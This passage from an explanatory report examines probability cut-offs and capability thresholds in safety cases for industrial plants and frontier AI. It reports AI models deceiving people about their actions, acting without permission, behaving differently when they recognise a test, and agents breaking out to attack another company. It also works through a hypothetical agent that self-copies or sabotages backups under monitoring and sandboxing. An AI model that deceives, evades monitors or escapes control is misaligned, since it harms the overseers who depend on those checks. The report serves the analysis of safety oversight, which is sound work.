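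With a cut-off at one in a million, the company's decision depends on whether it corrects the reported probability before or after screening. If it screens first, the reported $10^{-9}$ is below the cut-off, so the company drops the hazard and runs the plant as it is. If it corrects first, the probability becomes $10^{-5}$ and the hazard stays on the list. Running the plant unprotected is then worth about −99,900, so the company installs the safeguard.

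The difference arises because nobody corrects the probability of a hazard that has been removed from the list. If the company kept the hazard on the list with a probability of zero and then applied the formula, it would still get $10^{-5}$. Ord and colleagues make the related observation that when a report calls a disaster impossible, *p* is zero, but the corrected probability can still be substantial.

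How often are careful arguments wrong? Ord and colleagues collected several indirect measures:

- A study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

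These do not measure the error rate of safety cases, and many of the errors were harmless. But an error rate far below one in a thousand would need some explanation. Ord and colleagues divide the faults into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

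One analysis put the chance that a US particle collider would create strangelets capable of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion per year, but it depended on new assumptions that could also be wrong.

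A physicist discussing CERN's Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. *Probing the Improbable* suggests why such a number is of little use. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the added risk from a faulty argument must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster given that it was wrong would have to be below 0.15 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws the same conclusion for courts, that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mainly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

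The weak point of this reasoning is *r*, the probability of disaster if the argument fails. A faulty proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge likely to fall. If a wrong argument left only a one-in-a-million chance that the hazard was present at the plant, the correction would only double the reported $10^{-9}$. Experience can sometimes put an upper limit on *r*. If thousands of similar plants have run for many years without an explosion, their record is evidence of safety that does not depend on the company's calculation. There is much less experience of this kind for a new physics experiment.

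Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake could make the true probability lower as well as higher, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Their argument does not prohibit dropping a pencil on the grounds that someone might be wrong about its safety. Without any plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. In their example, the correction raises one in a billion to about one in a million. Someone who gives the correction only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

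Independent arguments reduce the correction. A 2008 study of black holes at CERN gave three arguments for safety: the black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they would be unable to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires; and any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars. A disaster would require a flaw in all three arguments. Ord and colleagues also recommend that others repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it.

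The chance that an argument is wrong limits how low a cut-off can usefully go. Suppose an argument for excluding an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. To meet the waste rule's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the event's probability must be below 1 in 100,000 a year even if the argument is wrong. The rock record may show this for some geological events, but a laboratory test lasting a few years probably would not show it for the failure of a new kind of container.

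### Checking whether the order matters

An engineer can test her own safety case for these problems if she has a register of everything the screens remove, with each item's estimated probability, its worst loss and the argument for the estimate.

**Rerunning the screens in another order.** Suppose a tank can rupture in three ways, each with an estimated probability of $3\times 10^{-7}$. All three estimates come from one model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the total probability of rupture is one in a thousand, split equally among the three ways. The cut-off is one in a million.

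| Order of steps | Probability at the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, group, correct | $3\times 10^{-7}$ for each way | Dropped |
| Group, screen, correct | $9\times 10^{-7}$ together | Dropped |
| Correct, screen, group | About $6.3\times 10^{-7}$ for each way | Dropped |
| Group, correct, screen | About $1.9\times 10^{-6}$ together | Kept |

The rupture drops out whenever the screen comes first or second. If the engineer tried only the first three orders in the table, she might wrongly conclude that the order does not matter. Moving the screen to the end shows that it does. When there are too many steps to try every order, putting the screen last is the most useful test, because grouping and correction can then act on everything the screen might remove.

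An analyst can check a screen by adding up the probabilities of what it discarded. The three ways of rupturing have a combined probability of $9\times 10^{-7}$, even before correction. If the loss is ten billion, they could change the difference between two options by as much as 9,000. When the hazard is left out, running the plant as it is beats the safeguard by only 10, so the discarded ruptures could reverse the ranking. This is the $qR$ test described earlier. For a large model, the analyst can lower the cut-off tenfold and see whether the ranking changes.

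She has to be careful with corrections that share a source. If one model justified a hundred exclusions, they could all be wrong together. The chance that the model is wrong is still one in a thousand, and she should count it once for the whole group. She should then estimate how probable a disaster of any of the hundred kinds would be if the model were wrong.

**The check should be repeated after each design change.** Suppose the known hazards retained in the calculation have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and the discarded ones $9\times 10^{-7}$. The discarded hazards then make up less than 1 per cent of the total probability. A redesign cuts the known hazards to one in a million. The plant is much safer, but the discarded hazards, though unchanged, are now almost half of the total. In one of the letters behind NRC's 2026 guide, the agency's advisory committee warned of a tendency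 to believe that new designs are perfect, especially those that eliminate the main failures of older ones. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* covers the design stage from the choice of a concept to the detailed specification, so an engineer can repeat the check well before construction.

A change can also link hazards that used to be independent, for instance by running two backup pumps from the same cable. Small increases in risk can also add up. The NRC's proposed rule would let reactor operators use calculated risk figures to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk and so does not need advance approval on those grounds. If each change adds 0.9 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, twenty changes add 18 in a million. An engineer who compares each new design only with the previous one will never see an increase above one in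 a million, and so should also compare it with the plant that the regulator first approved.

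## Probability and capability screens in safety cases for advanced AI

AI developers have borrowed the safety case from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested it as a tool for governing the most capable ("frontier") models. AI developers mostly screen for what a model can do, whereas a reactor analyst usually compares a hazard's estimated frequency with a limit.

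Developers began publishing rules of this kind in September 2023. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies promised such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. It counted twelve published policies. The European Union's code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chairs describe it as voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models.

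OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases about alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) have departed from older industries' established methods.

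### Which risks enter the analysis

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds only for capabilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm and that the company can measure. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is plausible if someone can describe how the capability would bring it about. This judgement involves no numerical probability, much like the Teller committee's search for credible reactor accidents.

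Under the measurement condition, a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, however likely it is, though OpenAI may still study it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so the criteria may change.

What gets analysed also depends on legal definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the "catastrophic" risks in a Californian law and the "systemic" risks in the AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internally used models only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing human oversight. An internally used model can therefore be analysed for that risk but not for others.

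At the next step, developers who sign the EU code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapter itself, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), allows estimates in words as well as numbers, so a developer can write "unlikely" where a reactor analyst would have to give a frequency.

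### Thresholds for what a model can do

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches High needs enough safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help
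- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal

A capability screen is close to the second of Adler's three uses for a cut-off, in which the test decides whether more work is necessary. Unlike a probability cut-off, it can't be defeated by splitting a risk into many unlikely routes of attack, because a model that can break into hardened systems is over the threshold however many routes an analyst lists.

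Assessing each capability against a separate threshold can still miss combined risks. A model just below the thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement might be more dangerous than a model slightly above one threshold and far below the other, but only the second model would trigger extra safeguards.

In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not register gains from step-by-step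 reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through better reasoning without crossing a threshold.

The EU code also contains a relative test. Developers normally have to let independent evaluators examine a model, but they can skip this if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. (They can also skip it if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.) As with successive changes to a reactor, small increases in risk could add up unless developers compare new models only with fully evaluated ones.

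### When the test is inconclusive

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this assessment on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert opinion. The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

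OpenAI acted before it had a clear result, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a response to interrupt risky activity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but the company was applying its strictest safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had more evidence and designated Astra its first Critical model. If it had waited for that evidence, staff would have spent another 25 days working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

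Taken literally, a rule that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a capability resembles the precautionary screen. Hardly anyone can completely rule out a hidden ability in a model, so every model would need the strictest controls. OpenAI evidently means something narrower, since it did not treat its earlier models this way. The phrase therefore implies an unstated minimum probability, like the verbal cut-offs that Adler describes.

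Expected utility gives one way to estimate that limit. Suppose strict controls cost 10, and working on a Critical model without them carries an expected loss of 1,000. The controls are worthwhile if the model has more than a 1 per cent chance of being Critical. Strong results on hard cyber tests could easily justify a probability above 1 per cent, but the probability is probably below that if the model fails simple tests.

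Whether controls apply by default also affects how carefully developers test. If controls apply only after a developer shows that its model has crossed the threshold, a vague test leads to less caution, and the developer has a reason to leave it vague. A vague test leads to more caution if controls apply until the developer shows that the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI also uses the cautious default for quicker decisions. When a monitor flags an activity and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company pauses the activity. Its training guidelines also address the risk that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often this happens and set "blocking thresholds" for it. Otherwise, a developer might treat a model's good behaviour under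 observation as conclusive.

### Accepting the risk that remains

OpenAI's framework allows a release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Whether they do is a judgement informed by capability tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, under the guidelines on training a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior managers in research and safety and to the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If each judges the run independently, the order in which they decide doesn't affect the outcome, because a single veto is enough to stop the run.

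Under the EU code, a developer specifies its criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to proceed. It judges each risk and the overall risk, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of tolerance but have to set measurable, capability-based tiers in advance. They therefore cannot relax the criteria after an unfavourable result. Two developers with identical models could still reach opposite decisions if one tolerates more risk.

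Acceptance can also be conditional. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Some decisions depend on how a model behaves rather than what it can do. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because of its behavior in tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

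| Decision | Kind of test | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger | Judgement of plausibility and severity, and whether the company can measure it | No threshold if it can't measure the danger |
| Whether a model needs Critical-level safeguards | Capability tests and expert judgement | OpenAI applied them to Astra provisionally |
| Whether a flagged activity may continue at OpenAI | Review by staff | The activity pauses after 30 minutes |
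| Whether an OpenAI training run may go ahead | Judgement of a safety case | Any senior reviewer can stop it |
| Whether to proceed under the EU code | Criteria set in advance, informed by estimates of likelihood and severity | The developer must first judge the risks acceptable |

### One monitor and two pathways

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to use an AI agent in its own network. The agent could cause a disaster by copying itself to outside computers or by sabotaging the company's backups, but not both. Each pathway has a probability of $10^{-4}$. A single monitor would cut both probabilities to $10^{-7}$. The monitor costs 10, and a disaster would cause a loss of ten billion. The company ignores any pathway with a probability below $10^{-6}$.

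Suppose the company credits the monitor first. Both pathways then fall below the cut-off, so the company drops them from the analysis. Later, someone ranks the safeguards by benefit and cost. The analysis no longer contains any hazard for the monitor to reduce, so the monitor appears to cost 10 and achieve nothing, and the company removes it.

If the company applies the cut-off before crediting the monitor, both pathways stay. The ranking then shows that the monitor prevents an expected loss of almost two million, and the company keeps the monitor.

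| Order of steps | Pathways in the final ranking | Monitor | Actual probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, screen, rank | None | Removed | $2\times 10^{-4}$ |
| Screen, credit, rank | Both | Kept | $2\times 10^{-7}$ |

The earlier advice to test a safety case by moving the screen to the end applies to cases like the tank example, where the steps before the screen only grouped the hazards and corrected their probabilities. Crediting the monitor is different because it assumes a choice that the company can still reverse. The company has judged an agent without a monitor using $10^{-7}$, which is the correct probability for an agent with one.

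At the plant, this mistake could not occur, since the company's choice had no effect on whether the hazard was present. The new example can take the same form if the states describe what the agent would attempt and whether the monitor would catch it:

| State, for each pathway | Probability | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries, and the monitor would catch it | $9.99\times 10^{-5}$ | Safe | Disaster |
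| The agent tries, and the monitor would miss it | $10^{-7}$ | Disaster | Disaster |

The cut-off now removes only the second row, where the monitor makes no difference. It keeps the first row, which contains the whole case for the monitor. So the de minimis rule gives the right answer here if the company applies it to states that do not depend on its own choice.

Because both pathways depend on the same monitor, one mistake about it affects them both. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the tests were misleading and the monitor catches nothing. The probability of each pathway with the monitor in place is then

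$$0.99\times 10^{-7}+0.01\times 10^{-4}\approx 1.1\times 10^{-6},$$

which is just above the cut-off. Both would return to the analysis even if the company had credited the monitor first.

### Which procedures would prevent the mistake

OpenAI's capability thresholds prevent the first half of this problem. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, so installing a good monitor does not bring the model back below it. OpenAI then decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. This is the safer order in the example, but it does not protect against a danger that has no threshold.

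Commitment 5 of the EU code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires safeguards throughout a model's life that keep systemic risks acceptable. A developer who removed a monitor and let the risk rise to an unacceptable level would break this commitment. The requirement to judge the overall risk also helps when many small risks add up. Neither requirement helps if the analyst has already deleted the risk pathways from the analysis, because her total will omit them.

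OpenAI's training guidelines could expose the deletion, because the dissenting report's author might ask why the two pathways are missing. The guidelines also require the company to have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case. They give a newly found security flaw as an example, and removing a monitor the case relies on ought to count as another. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the invented company makes its mistake when it deploys the agent.

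OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers the later stages too. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient, and it uses several layers so that it depends less on any single one. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone.

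The layers also change between stages. OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. Such a change could make an excluded hazard possible again. If a team excluded a pathway during training because the sandbox blocked it, the team has to put it back on the list of hazards before the model leaves the sandbox.

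If a register of excluded hazards lists every safeguard that each exclusion depends on, removing or weakening a safeguard can automatically return the hazard to the analysis. The hazard should also return when a new model is introduced. InfoCom reports that, by OpenAI's own findings, monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so a monitor that cut a risk a thousandfold for one model may reduce it less for the next.

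### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Many people would object that a figure such as $10^{-4}$ for an AI disaster is meaningless. John Maynard Keynes held that some events have no calculable probability. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply this to pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots", and think we can only tell stories about them. On this view, the invented company has no sound basis for comparing its numbers with any cut-off.

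Phillips-Robins gives two replies. The first is Milton Friedman's argument that we may treat people as if they assigned probabilities even if they won't state any. Someone at a crossing has to walk or wait, and either choice reflects a view about the traffic. The second is the Dutch book argument, an attempt to infer a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. If those bets violate the laws of probability, an opponent can combine them so that she loses money whatever happens. Critics answer that a sensible person may refuse to bet on outlandish events. Phillips-Robins accepts that she can refuse a bet, but a policymaker cannot avoid choosing a policy.

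These replies establish that a developer's decisions imply some view of the probability. They do not make that view accurate, and testing helps only up to a point. To be 95 per cent confident that an event has a probability below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent trials in which it never happens:

| Claim in the example | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 | About 3,000 attempts, all caught |
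| A pathway has a probability below $10^{-4}$ without the monitor | About 30,000 uses without an attempt |
| A pathway has a probability below $10^{-7}$ with the monitor | About 30 million uses without a disaster |

The first two tests might be practical, and a company could multiply their results instead of running the third. But multiplying works only if the agent behaves in real use as it does in tests, and if any real attempts are no harder to catch than the staged ones.

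A developer can set a capability threshold without stating a probability, but it still has to judge the risk. If it reserves its strictest safeguards for models that can break into "many" hardened systems, it has decided that weaker safeguards are enough for a model that can break into a few.

The objection also counts more against cut-offs than against expected utility. In the example, the monitor is worth its cost if the combined probability of the two pathways is above about one in a billion. The company should therefore keep the monitor even if its estimate of $2\times 10^{-4}$ is a hundred thousand times too high. The cut-off is much more sensitive to error. With the monitor in place, each pathway has an estimated probability of $10^{-7}$, and an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten is enough to make the company ignore a hazard that belongs in the analysis.
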